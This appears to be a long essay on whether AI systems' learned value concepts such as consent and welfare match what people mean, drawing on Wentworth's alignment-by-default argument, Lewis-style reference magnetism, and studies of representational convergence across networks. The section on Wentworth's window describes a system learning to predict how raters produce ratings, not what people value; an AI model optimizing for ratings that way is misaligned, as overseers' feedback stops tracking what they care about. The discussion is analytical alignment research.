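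People often can't see whether their desires are fulfilled. A man who wants his wife to be faithful will give the same answers to a questionnaire whether she is faithful or he just hasn't found out that she isn't. The nearby proxy is feeling that you have what you want, and surveys show how hard it is to distinguish this from actually having it. People's ratings of how far they were fulfilling their desires correlated at 0.98 with their satisfaction with that fulfilment, though this may be partly because they looked back at their ratings before answering. The proxy is also high for people who have lowered their hopes to match what they can get, such as a prisoner who has stopped wanting to travel.

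The goods on an objective list leave more public evidence, such as medical records, letters between friends and published books, but the learner may give too much weight to the ones people write about or count. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, found a similar pattern when they asked four language models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts about their lives.

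In the survey, people who felt free to shape their lives were much more satisfied, but all four models gave this freedom too little weight. They also underestimated the effect of income. Poor health and unemployment went with lower satisfaction, but the models exaggerated both effects, and three of the four gave education too much weight. A system that weighted welfare this way would assign little harm to locking the care home's garden door.

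The models' average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because researchers fitted the regression to other people's answers from the same survey. The models were also fairly small, and newer ones may do better. The pattern of errors is more informative than their size. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to models treating things as alike when the words for them are alike.

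To test this, the researchers gave the models invented research linking life satisfaction to made-up experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and then asked about experiences whose descriptions fell between the two. In three of the four models, the predictions changed smoothly with the wording. The models probably had nothing else to use, since nobody has facts about unicorn voices. Still, the result shows how a model may extend a concept to new cases when it lacks evidence about them.

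Welfare therefore seems to face a different danger from consent. Mood, satisfaction, desire fulfilment and health differ often enough, and leave enough evidence, that a good predictor will probably keep a separate concept of each. A value feature for "welfare" could end up matching any of these concepts, and prediction doesn't make the one the developer meant more likely.

### Wentworth's window

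A developer can try to select the right concept by giving the system feedback. Wentworth hoped that a few labelled examples would pick out a concept the system had already learned by prediction. One commenter on *Alignment By Default* compared this to a stranger who doesn't speak your language pointing at two power outlets in turn. You will assume he means power outlets, not places where one shouldn't stick a screwdriver.

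Feedback is never a perfect guide to what people value. Human raters get tired, and a confident answer can fool them. A system could therefore learn either what people value or how these raters produce their ratings, and the second fits the feedback better. Wentworth describes a window in which the system can still learn what people value. The feedback has to be good enough to show the system that it should use its model of human values, but too poor for the system to work out how the raters arrived at their answers. He adds that this window "may not even exist".

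Minimum description length shows what determines the size of the window. Suppose that the system has a million concepts, one of which is what people value. Singling out that concept takes about 20 bits, and a yes-or-no rating supplies at most one bit, so the system needs at least 20 ratings. Now suppose that the raters are wrong in 1 case in 20, always in the same recognizable circumstances, and that a model of their habits takes an extra 1,000 bits. As in the table, that model saves 0.286 bits per rating, so including it makes the total description shorter after about 3,500 ratings. The window would then run from a few dozen ratings to about 3,500. These figures are also only illustrative.

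More feedback would therefore eventually make things worse, but only because the raters' mistakes follow a pattern. If the mistakes were random, modeling the raters' habits wouldn't help the system predict their ratings, and the developer could safely collect millions of ratings. Any errors in the feedback should therefore be ones the system can't predict, but tired or gullible people probably make predictable ones.

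A reader of Wentworth's post raised a more serious problem. A system that is very good at prediction will already have concepts of what various groups of people say about values, so describing the raters may take only another 20 bits, not 1,000. The training that made human values easy to specify has then made the raters' opinion just as easy to specify. The raters' opinion is therefore favored from the start and leads by almost 29 bits after 100 ratings, which leaves almost no window in which human values are favored. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically why he had given the plan only a 10–20% chance.

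He did offer some reasons for hope. He thinks natural abstractions are usually far apart, so few of them may be close to human values, although he hadn't yet written up an argument for this. If so, a system that can't model the raters exactly might use human values as the best available approximation of their judgments. But he accepted that this works only while the system doesn't fully optimize its training objective, because the true optimum is to do what earns good ratings. Experiments that train models toward a chosen value can test which concept they pick up.

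### When one concept becomes two

A system can also face this choice after training, if it learns that something it treated as one concept is really two. Sommers describes a customer who buys an item only for the reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, saying that a camera is a bicycle. In the other, the clerk tells the truth about the item but lies about the points.

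People said that the lie about the points mattered more to the customer than the lie about the item (6.31 versus 5.46 out of 7). But they also thought that the customer had consented more when the lie was about the points (4.72 versus 3.68). They seem to distinguish between agreeing to the thing itself and agreeing to the terms, and to count mainly the first as consent.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave the same stories to eight language models, and seven showed the same pattern for consent. So models apparently learned the distinction from ordinary text, even though legal doctrine implies the opposite pattern. The models saw much less consent overall, with averages of 2.42 for the lie about the points and 2.08 for the lie about the item. Arbel suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that later safety training made them stricter.

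It isn't clear exactly which features belong to the act a person consents to and which are only its terms. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that researchers need a way to measure what is "essential" to an act without relying on people's judgments about consent, or the explanation becomes circular.

Suppose that a system values getting people's consent, and its world model splits consent into agreement to the item and agreement to the terms. The value could then attach to one concept or both. If it attaches only to agreement to the item, the system will describe the camera correctly but may lie about the points. If it attaches to both, the system has to get honest agreement to the item and the terms, as the standard philosophical account requires.

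Sometimes the value should go to neither. A care-home manager who wants the residents to be calm at night might discover that the night staff have sedated some of the calm ones, and that the rest have stopped asking for help because nobody comes. She would realize that she had cared about calm only as a sign that people were comfortable, and she wouldn't start valuing sedation or despair.

She can do this because she has another value to fall back on. A system might not have one, or might not use it. If its training included no case where someone agreed to the thing but not the terms, its feedback fits both parts equally well. Which part it ends up valuing may then depend on which is simpler or more active inside the network.

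*Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* recommends asking what a concept is for when experts and the public disagree about it. If the purpose of consent is to let people control what happens to them, the customer who wanted the points has lost that control, and the value should cover the terms as well. But a concept can have two purposes that conflict. Consent also lets people rely on each other's word, and a shop would find it difficult to rely on a customer's word if it had to cancel a sale after every misunderstanding.

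The phrase "human values" may be an example. The commenter who described the power outlets distinguished what people ordinarily mean by the phrase from the values an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection. He said he wouldn't recognize the philosopher's version even if he saw ten examples of it. A language model can learn the ordinary version from text, but he expected an AI that maximized it to produce a lot of showy virtue and do little to make the world better.

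## If a value word refers to the nearest natural property, is the slide an error?

English speakers once called whales fish. Biologists who stopped doing so didn't lose the concept of a fish, and most people would say that the earlier speakers were wrong about whales. If value words work the same way, a system whose concept of consent moves away from ordinary use hasn't necessarily lost the concept, and the feature it learned could be an improvement on ordinary use.

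### How naturalness could settle what a word means

The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that the way people use a word leaves too many candidates for what it refers to. People apply "green" to emeralds, but every emerald they have examined is also grue, which means green if found before the year 3000 and blue otherwise. It doesn't help to add that they would call emeralds green whenever anyone found them, because we can reinterpret "emerald" too, as Mokriski (2020) points out in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*. Let a "gremerald" be an emerald if found before 3000 and a sapphire otherwise. If "emerald" means gremerald and "green" means grue, then "all emeralds are green, whenever anyone finds them" is still true.

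Lewis's remedy was to add a second requirement. A good interpretation has to fit how people use their words, but it should also assign natural properties to those words. Lewis called this second virtue eligibility, and Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, explains how to measure it. The measure uses a language that has words only for logical notions, such as "and", "not" and "everything", and for the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, which Lewis expected physics to discover. A property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in this language is. In the simplest version, we count the logical connectives, so "has positive charge and a mass of 1 kg" scores 1. To score an interpretation of a whole language, we add up the scores of the properties it assigns. The interpretation with the lowest total is the most eligible.

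Nobody can write out "green" in the language of physics. Mokriski argues that we can still compare green with grue, because the definition of grue contains the definitions of green and blue as well as a date:

length(grue) ≈ length(green) + length(blue) + length(discovered before 3000).

In this theory, which philosophers call reference magnetism, naturalness helps settle what a word means in two ways. With "green", it breaks a tie between candidate meanings that fit people's use equally well. It can also outweigh use. People have often called fool's gold "gold", so "gold or fool's gold" may fit their use better than "gold" does, yet hardly anyone thinks the word means that. Naturalness can make a whole community wrong about cases it has already judged only by outweighing use.

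Williams thinks this matches how people talk about discoveries. When physicists found that simultaneity is relative, they concluded that earlier people had held false beliefs about simultaneity. They could have said those beliefs were true but about something less interesting, but nobody wanted to. Williams suggests we react the same way when we find deep tensions in the everyday idea of justice.

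### Could "knows" mean justified true belief?

According to one traditional theory, knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads ten past four from a station clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. They call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper convinced almost everyone in the field that the theory was false.

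Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that these cases aren't decisive. A theory of knowledge should fit as many of our intuitions as it can, but it should also be simple, avoid unacceptable consequences, and pick out something theoretically significant. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief fits our intuitions poorly, but it seems to do better on the other tests than its rivals, which need complicated, disjunctive definitions to handle the counterexamples. If it does best overall, then "knows" refers to justified true belief, and the woman at the station knows the time, even though that sounds strange. Weatherson considers this possible, though perhaps not likely.

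The word "star" provides a precedent. People used to call Mars a star and deny that the sun was one, because they thought the important thing about stars was that they shine in the night sky. But most of the things they called stars had something more important in common. Weatherson notes that people could have discovered this by studying only the other things they called stars, without learning anything new about Mars or the sun.

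The verdict on "knows" depends on how much each condition in a theory should count against it compared with each wrong answer it gives, and nobody has established this. Suppose justified true belief has three conditions and gets 95 of 100 test cases right, while a rival has fifteen conditions and gets all 100 right. If a condition counts as much as a wrong answer, justified true belief has a penalty of 3 + 5 = 8 and the rival has 15, so justified true belief wins. If a condition counts only a tenth as much, the penalties are 5.3 and 1.5, and the rival wins.

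It can't favour simplicity very much, however. "Said yes" has one condition, and the standard account of consent adds four more. If simplicity counted for enough, "consent" would refer to saying yes, and a signature at gunpoint would be valid consent. Weatherson allows a theory to reform our judgments but not to overturn nearly all of them, and he gives extra credit to a theory that can explain why we were misled. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained this intuition away by pointing out that it is odd to call an action voluntary unless there is something suspect about it. Nobody has a similar explanation of why we might wrongly deny that people consent at gunpoint.

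Even for "knows", the argument has not won general agreement. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* criticises Weatherson's defence of the justified-true-belief theory and offers a new defence, but still concludes that the theory is false.

### What Lewis himself believed

Philosophers usually credit Lewis with the view that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held it. Lewis's own theory starts with conventions about whole sentences. English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they all know this about one another, so the sentence is evidence of rain. These conventions depend on what the speakers intend and expect, so the problem of too many candidate meanings first comes up for thoughts.

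Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. She may want soup and believe that ordering will bring her some, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering will bring her one. We can reject the second interpretation because people don't normally want mud. But she might also want soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and nothing she sees or does counts against this. Lewis used naturalness to exclude such interpretations. Schwarz doubts that he needed it, since wanting such soup is even more unusual than wanting mud.

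Lewis also used naturalness to interpret sentences too long for anyone to understand, by taking the simplest extension of the rules that govern shorter ones. In both cases naturalness settles only what use leaves open. The passages in which it outweighs use come mainly from his reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that nothing fixes what words refer to. Lewis wrote there that he was accepting Putnam's framing of the problem and that it would be better to start with thoughts. In *Lewis on magnetism*, a later exchange with critics, Schwarz adds that the popular version leaves out the conventions that Lewis thought language rested on.

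Schwarz also objects to the popular view itself. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Members of the administration alone are a far more natural class, so on that view "poiu" might mean only them, without anyone knowing. Schwarz thinks that if people use a sentence to tell each other one thing, it can't secretly mean another.

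He explains the whales differently. If "fish" has always excluded whales, that is because speakers wanted the word to cover animals that resemble typical fish in their biology, not just their looks. "Bachelor" doesn't work this way. Nobody expects to learn that an unmarried man isn't a bachelor because he lacks some hidden feature of typical bachelors.

If Schwarz is right, people can misapply a value word only in ways that their own use of the word allows for. The care-home manager who learned about silent infections was willing to let a blood test correct her judgment that a cheerful woman was well. In this respect "well" is like "fish". "Consent" seems closer to "bachelor", because it is hard to imagine a discovery about typical agreements showing that a very drunk person's signature was valid.

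### Why would physics attract our words?

Williams finds several problems with measuring naturalness from physics, most obviously that nobody knows how to define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of microscopic particles. Adding the vocabulary of chemistry and biology would help, but Williams still doesn't see how to define thick ethical concepts. If cruelty is shapeless, as McDowell thought possible, it has no such definition, and a word could refer to it only if its fit with use outweighed its unnaturalness.

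Mokriski thinks philosophers exaggerate this difficulty. We may be able to define a person by what a person can do, instead of listing every arrangement of particles that would make one, and some properties above the level of physics may be perfectly natural too. This seems reasonable, but the more high-level properties we count as perfectly natural, the less the result depends on physics. Someone who thinks welfare is perfectly natural needs to give a reason.

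It is also unclear why being fundamental should make a property easier to refer to. The ancient Romans knew nothing about charge, yet on Lewis's measure their words meant what they did partly because of how the things they talked about relate to charge. A defender can answer that a theory of meaning only needs to give the right results. Williams adds that the choice of measure may be partly a convention, like which side of the road people drive on. For instance, we could systematically rearrange which objects our words refer to without changing when any whole sentence is true. This kind of convention is harmless for value words, since "the patient consented" would be true of the same patients under either scheme, but it would matter a great deal if a measure changed which patients count as having consented.

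Williams prefers to measure simplicity in something like a cleaned-up version of English. This avoids having to define "string" in terms of particles, but it makes naturalness depend on what people already have words for. Suppose another community has a colour word that covers slightly bluer shades than "green" does. If English set the standard, their word might mean green even though they clearly use it differently, so Williams adds every similar colour to the list of eligible properties. On this version of the theory, being simple for a neural network doesn't make a concept more natural unless it is also simple in human terms.

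### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers apply reference magnetism to ethics mainly because it seems to explain how people with very different moral views can disagree. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water". If one of them says "water isn't H₂O", she isn't contradicting us, because her word refers to a different liquid.

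Horgan and Timmons adapted the story to moral words. Suppose our use of "wrong" follows rules about how people may treat each other, while its use on Moral Twin Earth follows the overall consequences of actions. Both populations use the word to criticise people and to decide what to do. We say it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and they say it isn't. If "wrong" refers on each planet to whatever best fits local use, both statements are true and nobody disagrees, as with water. But it seems obvious that the two populations do disagree.

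Mokriski names Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson among the philosophers who answer this with reference magnetism. On this view, if one highly natural moral property is close enough to both patterns of use, "wrong" refers to it on both planets, and at least one population is mistaken about the killing. Dunaway and McPherson treat degrees of naturalness as basic facts, so they don't have to define wrongness in terms of particles. Mokriski objects that without definitions to compare, philosophers will tend to judge their own favourite properties the most natural.

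The answer also assumes that only one such property is nearby. *Magnetism and Practical Terms* considers the possibility that several morally relevant properties are equally basic. Moral words would still be very stable, since a community could misapply "right" quite often and still refer to rightness. But a community whose use was different enough might refer to one of the other properties. Similarly, if there are several joints near ordinary use, a system's value feature might mistakenly slide to one that people weren't talking about.

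Other philosophers explain the disagreement without appealing to naturalness. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) argues that Boyd's theory of reference was never open to the objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on what a word refers to. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains the stable meaning of "wrong" by combining an account of how to interpret thinkers with assumptions about what is right and wrong. Perhaps the two populations don't need a shared meaning to disagree. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) points out that if one is for killing the person and the other is against it, they disagree about what to do, whatever their words refer to. Moral Twin Earth therefore gives reference magnetism only modest support.

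### The price of simplicity

If moral words tend to refer to more natural properties, then simpler moral theories are more likely to be true. Mokriski applies this to three theories of which actions are permissible. Act utilitarianism has the shortest definition: an action is permissible if no alternative would produce more overall well-being. But it conflicts badly with common moral judgments, since it permits murder whenever murder would produce the most well-being.

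Pluralism, which the philosopher W. D. Ross defended, fits those judgments much better. It includes separate duties to keep promises, avoid harming people and do good, and no deeper principle says which duty wins when they conflict. To state it fully, Mokriski has to say something like this: an action is permissible if it produces at least the amount Q of

W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + WᵥGᵥ,

where each G is a good such as knowledge or well-being and each W is its weight, and if it doesn't break any of the rules C₁ to Cₙ except in the circumstances listed for that rule. With ten rules and five exceptions to each, this comes to sixty clauses. The definition also needs weights for favouring one's family and for helping people who are worse off. Many of these numbers look arbitrary, because nothing explains why Q is the right amount and slightly more isn't.

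Rule utilitarianism falls between them. On this theory, an action is permissible if it follows the rules that we would expect to produce the most well-being if generally adopted. Those rules would probably protect promises and allow people to favour their families, because people live better that way. The rules may be as complicated as Ross's, but they follow from facts about people, so the definition doesn't have to include them. Mokriski argues that the theory balances fit and simplicity well, not that it is the best theory of all.

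The same reasoning would presumably apply to "welfare". Mokriski leaves open which theory of well-being is right, but a list of goods with a weight for each takes longer to define than pleasure minus pain. Hedonism would therefore start with an advantage, although many people reject it.

A pluralist can instead take the argument as a reason to reject reference magnetism. The length of a definition does not seem relevant to whether someone may break a promise. Mokriski replies that scientific realists accept very surprising explanations, such as quantum mechanics, and that moral realists should be equally open. But physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it predicted the results of experiments, and moral theories have no comparable test.

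Mokriski also describes a way to keep pluralism, which is to define "permissible" as whatever an idealised person's moral framework would permit. This definition is the same length whatever the framework contains, so utilitarianism no longer has an advantage. Values that depend on people's responses like this could have a fairly short definition and still give verdicts that follow no simple pattern.

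### When a slide would be a correction

These philosophers write about words and thoughts, and none discusses neural networks, so applying their theories to a learned feature is an inference. If the ordinary use of a value word differs from a nearby natural joint in some cases, the feature may stay with ordinary use or move to the joint. What people mean by the word may also follow either one.

| | The feature moves to the joint | The feature stays with use |
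|---|---|---|
| **People's meaning follows the joint** | The slide corrects the feature. | The feature repeats people's mistakes. |
| **People's meaning follows use** | The slide corrupts the feature (harmful drift). | The feature still picks out what people meant. |

Suppose a community of pluralists trains a system to do only what is permissible. The system at first gives weight to promises, but later judges actions only by how much well-being they produce. If "permissible" refers to the simpler property, the system now applies the word more accurately than the people who taught it, but if the word's meaning follows their use, the system has lost the concept. It makes the same choices either way, so the developers can't tell which has happened just by studying the network.

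The table applies only when the slide ends at a joint that is close enough to ordinary use to be a serious candidate for what the word refers to. "Said yes" and "rarely complains" are easy for a learner to represent, but that doesn't make them joints, and a slide toward either would normally be an error whichever theory of meaning is right.

Training on text should in any case keep a language model close to how people use "knows", because philosophers have written a great deal about why people in Gettier cases don't have knowledge. A model that treated "knows" as justified true belief would predict those texts badly. Training a system to forecast what happens to people, rather than what they say about it, would push it more towards the nearest natural property.

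### Is it the same kind of naturalness?

A concept that helps with prediction might not be natural in Lewis's sense. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson distinguishes properties that are basic to the structure of the world from properties that we can reasonably project from observed cases to unobserved ones. These seem to be different, though Lewis treated them as the same. Colours are easy to project, since a few green emeralds are good evidence about the rest, yet colours have no central role in the laws of nature. Being an electron is about as basic as a property can be, but someone who didn't already know this would have little reason to generalise from one electron to another.

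Weatherson argues that Lewis's theory of meaning needs the projectible kind of naturalness. We interpret people as having reasonable beliefs. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, but would need more evidence to believe that they are all grue. So we interpret her as believing that they are all green, and her word "green" means what it does because of what she believes. On this reading, naturalness affects meaning only indirectly. Weatherson calls the popular version of Lewis's view a useful rule of thumb, which puts his position between that version and Schwarz's.

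This brings Lewis's theory much closer to machine learning, because a predictor also has to generalise from limited data. But the properties that a network projects easily aren't always reasonable ones to project. The image classifiers, for example, had learned to generalise in a way that worked on ordinary photographs, but they mistook altered apples for toasters.

Reference magnetism and minimum description length both balance simplicity against fit, but not necessarily in the same way. Under minimum description length, any exception that improves predictions becomes worth learning once there is enough data. Reference magnetism has no such rule. People who refused to call the sun a star were mistaken, no matter how many times they refused.

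The two kinds of naturalness are therefore likely to coincide when existing usage doesn't settle how a concept applies to new cases and a natural joint is the obvious way to extend it. They are less likely to coincide when people have clearly considered a case and insist on an exception. A learner that predicts people well will keep the exception. Weatherson's reading of Lewis seems to permit this too, because someone can reasonably care about a distinction that isn't simple.

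### Would people accept the correction?

Even if reference magnetism is true, people might not want what their words refer to. Clarke-Doane argues that facts about what we ought to do don't settle what to do. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that there is another property, which he calls oughtTwin, and we oughtTwin not to kill the one. Someone who knew all about both properties could still wonder which to follow, and learning that the English word "ought" refers to the first wouldn't help.

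Clarke-Doane argues that a property's being more natural doesn't mean we should follow it, using an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a more natural property because all the foods that community likes contain a certain chemical element. This doesn't give that community better taste. If "natural" is supposed to tell us what to do, we can ask why we should follow what is natural instead of what is naturalTwin.

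Another reply is that knowing what we ought to do is the same as knowing what to do, so no question remains. Clarke-Doane thinks this works only if "settling" what to do means making a commitment, which isn't a further fact. His conclusion is controversial because it counts against every view on which moral judgments state facts, but a developer can accept a more limited version. People who ask a system to respect consent want it to protect something they care about, and a theory of reference can't show that something else would satisfy them.

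"What people meant" can refer either to what their words refer to or to what they cared about when they used them. A slide toward a joint might preserve the reference but lose what people cared about. The two often go together. They did with "fish", because people who wanted to classify animals welcomed a better classification.

People have accepted moral corrections too. Weatherson notes that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years, and hardly anyone now regrets that the judgment changed. A schoolteacher who used to beat children might come to agree that the beatings were cruel after learning how much the children had suffered, but a shorter definition of "cruel" would give him no reason to change his mind. A patient who signed a form while very drunk has even less reason to accept a simpler concept of consent that covers her signature. If philosophers convinced her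 that "consent" refers to this simpler concept, she would still want doctors to wait until she was sober, and she would need another word for what they had failed to get.

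## Do trained networks converge on the same concepts?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks trained separately on different data should learn many of the same concepts. Researchers have tested this mostly with photographs, captions and molecules, so their results are only indirect evidence about value concepts.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known version of the idea, that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, so a vision model and a language model that both infer what is in the scene should represent it in similar ways.

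### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors directly, because the lists of numbers may differ in length and the positions in them don't correspond. But they can compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs. For each network they compute a table of similarities,

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ),

where f(x) is the vector for input x and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give one the photographs and the other the captions.

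Global measures compare one whole table with the other. The most common is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If A and B are the two tables after centring, which removes the averages, then

CKA = Σ A(i, j) B(i, j) / √(Σ A(i, j)² · Σ B(i, j)²).

This works much like a correlation, and it equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

Neighbour measures compare networks using only each item's closest neighbours. For a photograph of a lighthouse in a set of about 1,000, the measure compares the ten photographs that the vision model places nearest to it with the ten captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. If four of the ten match, the lighthouse scores 0.4. The overall score is the average over all the photographs, and unrelated networks would get about 0.01.

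The two kinds of measure can disagree. A map that stretches the countryside and shrinks the cities can place every town beside the right neighbours but get most distances wrong. It would score well on the neighbour measure and worse on CKA.

### What Huh and colleagues found

Huh and colleagues mainly used the neighbour measure. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved the most visual tasks arranged photographs in similar ways, while weak models differed more from one another. They then compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia photographs and captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the photographs.

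The agreement was small in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair on 1,024 photographs, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues based their larger conclusion on the upward trend. They argued that it should continue because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one.

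*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that networks share some structure, that they share more of it as they improve, and that the shared structure is accurate. The neighbour scores are evidence for the first two. Huh and colleagues could support the third by pointing out that language models that agreed more with a vision model also did better at common-sense and maths problems. But networks could also become more alike by learning the same mistakes.

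### Correcting for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider networks produce longer vectors, and when the vectors are long compared with the number of inputs, the similarity score CKA is well above zero even for random, unrelated vectors. Deeper networks are more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 10 layers each give 100.

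The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, Gröger and colleagues take a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds, usually the 95th percentile. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

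Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how close. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

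Two later papers dispute whether the convergence is only local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA, unlike the neighbour measure, compares the whole arrangement and also depends on distances. To separate these two differences, they linked all the items in each network by a minimum spanning tree, the set of connections with the shortest total length, and counted the connections that two networks shared. This overlap rose with model size even after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared connections to match, the advantage of larger models faded, and the same happened with neighbours.

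However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the connections that the vision and language models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. Shi and colleagues also find that the correction can subtract more from larger models and reverse a real trend, because the threshold for CKA rises as a network's activity spreads over more dimensions. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, but the evidence for shared neighbours is much firmer.

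### From a thousand photographs to fifteen million

A photograph in a set of 1,000 has few close matches. If only two of the photographs show cars, both the vision model and the language model will probably place those two near each other. In a set of millions, the vision model can match a car to another seen from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The two models then disagree about which photograph is closest, although both matches are sensible.

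Koepke and colleagues found this effect when they enlarged the set. As it grew from 1,024 photographs to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Agreement stayed stable only when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to 1% of the set. With 15 million photographs, that means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours, which shows little more than that the two models put a photograph in the same broad region.

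Shi and colleagues reply that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set, so at least part of the fall comes from testing at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test gets finer, but they found that pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets. So networks can agree about fine detail, but these did so mainly when they had learned from the same kind of data.

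Koepke and colleagues wrote longer and longer descriptions of photographs from 1,000 categories, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. "Coarse" is a fair description of the overall pattern, but the two kinds of model also shared some finer structure. Their orderings of photographs within a category agreed 77–85% as well as those of two vision models.

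For value concepts, the most relevant comparison is between language models, since developers build most AI systems on them. Six language models from different families ordered items within categories almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But all six had learned from human-written text, much of it probably the same.

### The shared-data objection

Networks might agree because people supplied all their data, rather than because the world has joints that any learner would find. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect agreement about broad categories from "overlapping internet data".

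The clearest evidence comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas as text, and others took the positions of atoms in space. On materials like those in their training data, the better a model predicted energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this, and physics seems to be a favorable case for it.

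The training data mattered more than the design of the network. Two different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than two copies of one design trained on different datasets. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training, almost all did badly and produced similar representations that left out important information. These representations agreed less about close neighbours but more about the overall arrangement. High agreement can therefore mean that models have found the same structure or that they are missing the same information.

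Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks implies that the chemistry models differ because each has seen only a narrow part of chemistry. Each new kind of data rules out some representations that worked before, so more varied training should bring the models together. Huh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers joined the early layers of a network trained on photographs of objects to the later layers of one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still worked well.

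This reply is good for molecules, because chemists can keep collecting data that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is weaker for consent. More text about consent is more evidence of what people say about it, and many networks could learn the same human custom from that text, as they do with star signs.

A developer who only wants a system to share the human concept may not care where the agreement comes from. But the source matters once the system learns from data other than human writing, such as its own experiments, because that data may not support the concept.

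*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show what a representation is about. In a classic philosophical puzzle, horses usually cause a certain mental state, but cows also cause it on dark nights. The state could represent horses and mistake some cows for them, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". Similarly, two networks might learn exactly the same feature, which responds to almost every valid consent and to some signatures obtained by fraud. This similarity wouldn't show whether the feature represents consent and is sometimes wrong, or represents "said yes".

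### Do shared representations bring shared reasoning?

Two models may represent a situation in the same way but reason about it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 language models and 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Part of this drop may have little to do with reasoning, because late layers prepare the output and the models split words into different fragments.

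The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Maths was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, while science and common sense problems can be answered correctly in several ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

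They then trained a probe on one model to predict when that model would be right, and tested it on another model. It was correct 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common result. Removing the activity the probe relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on how they chose the problems. The models seem to have made little use of the information, even though it was present.

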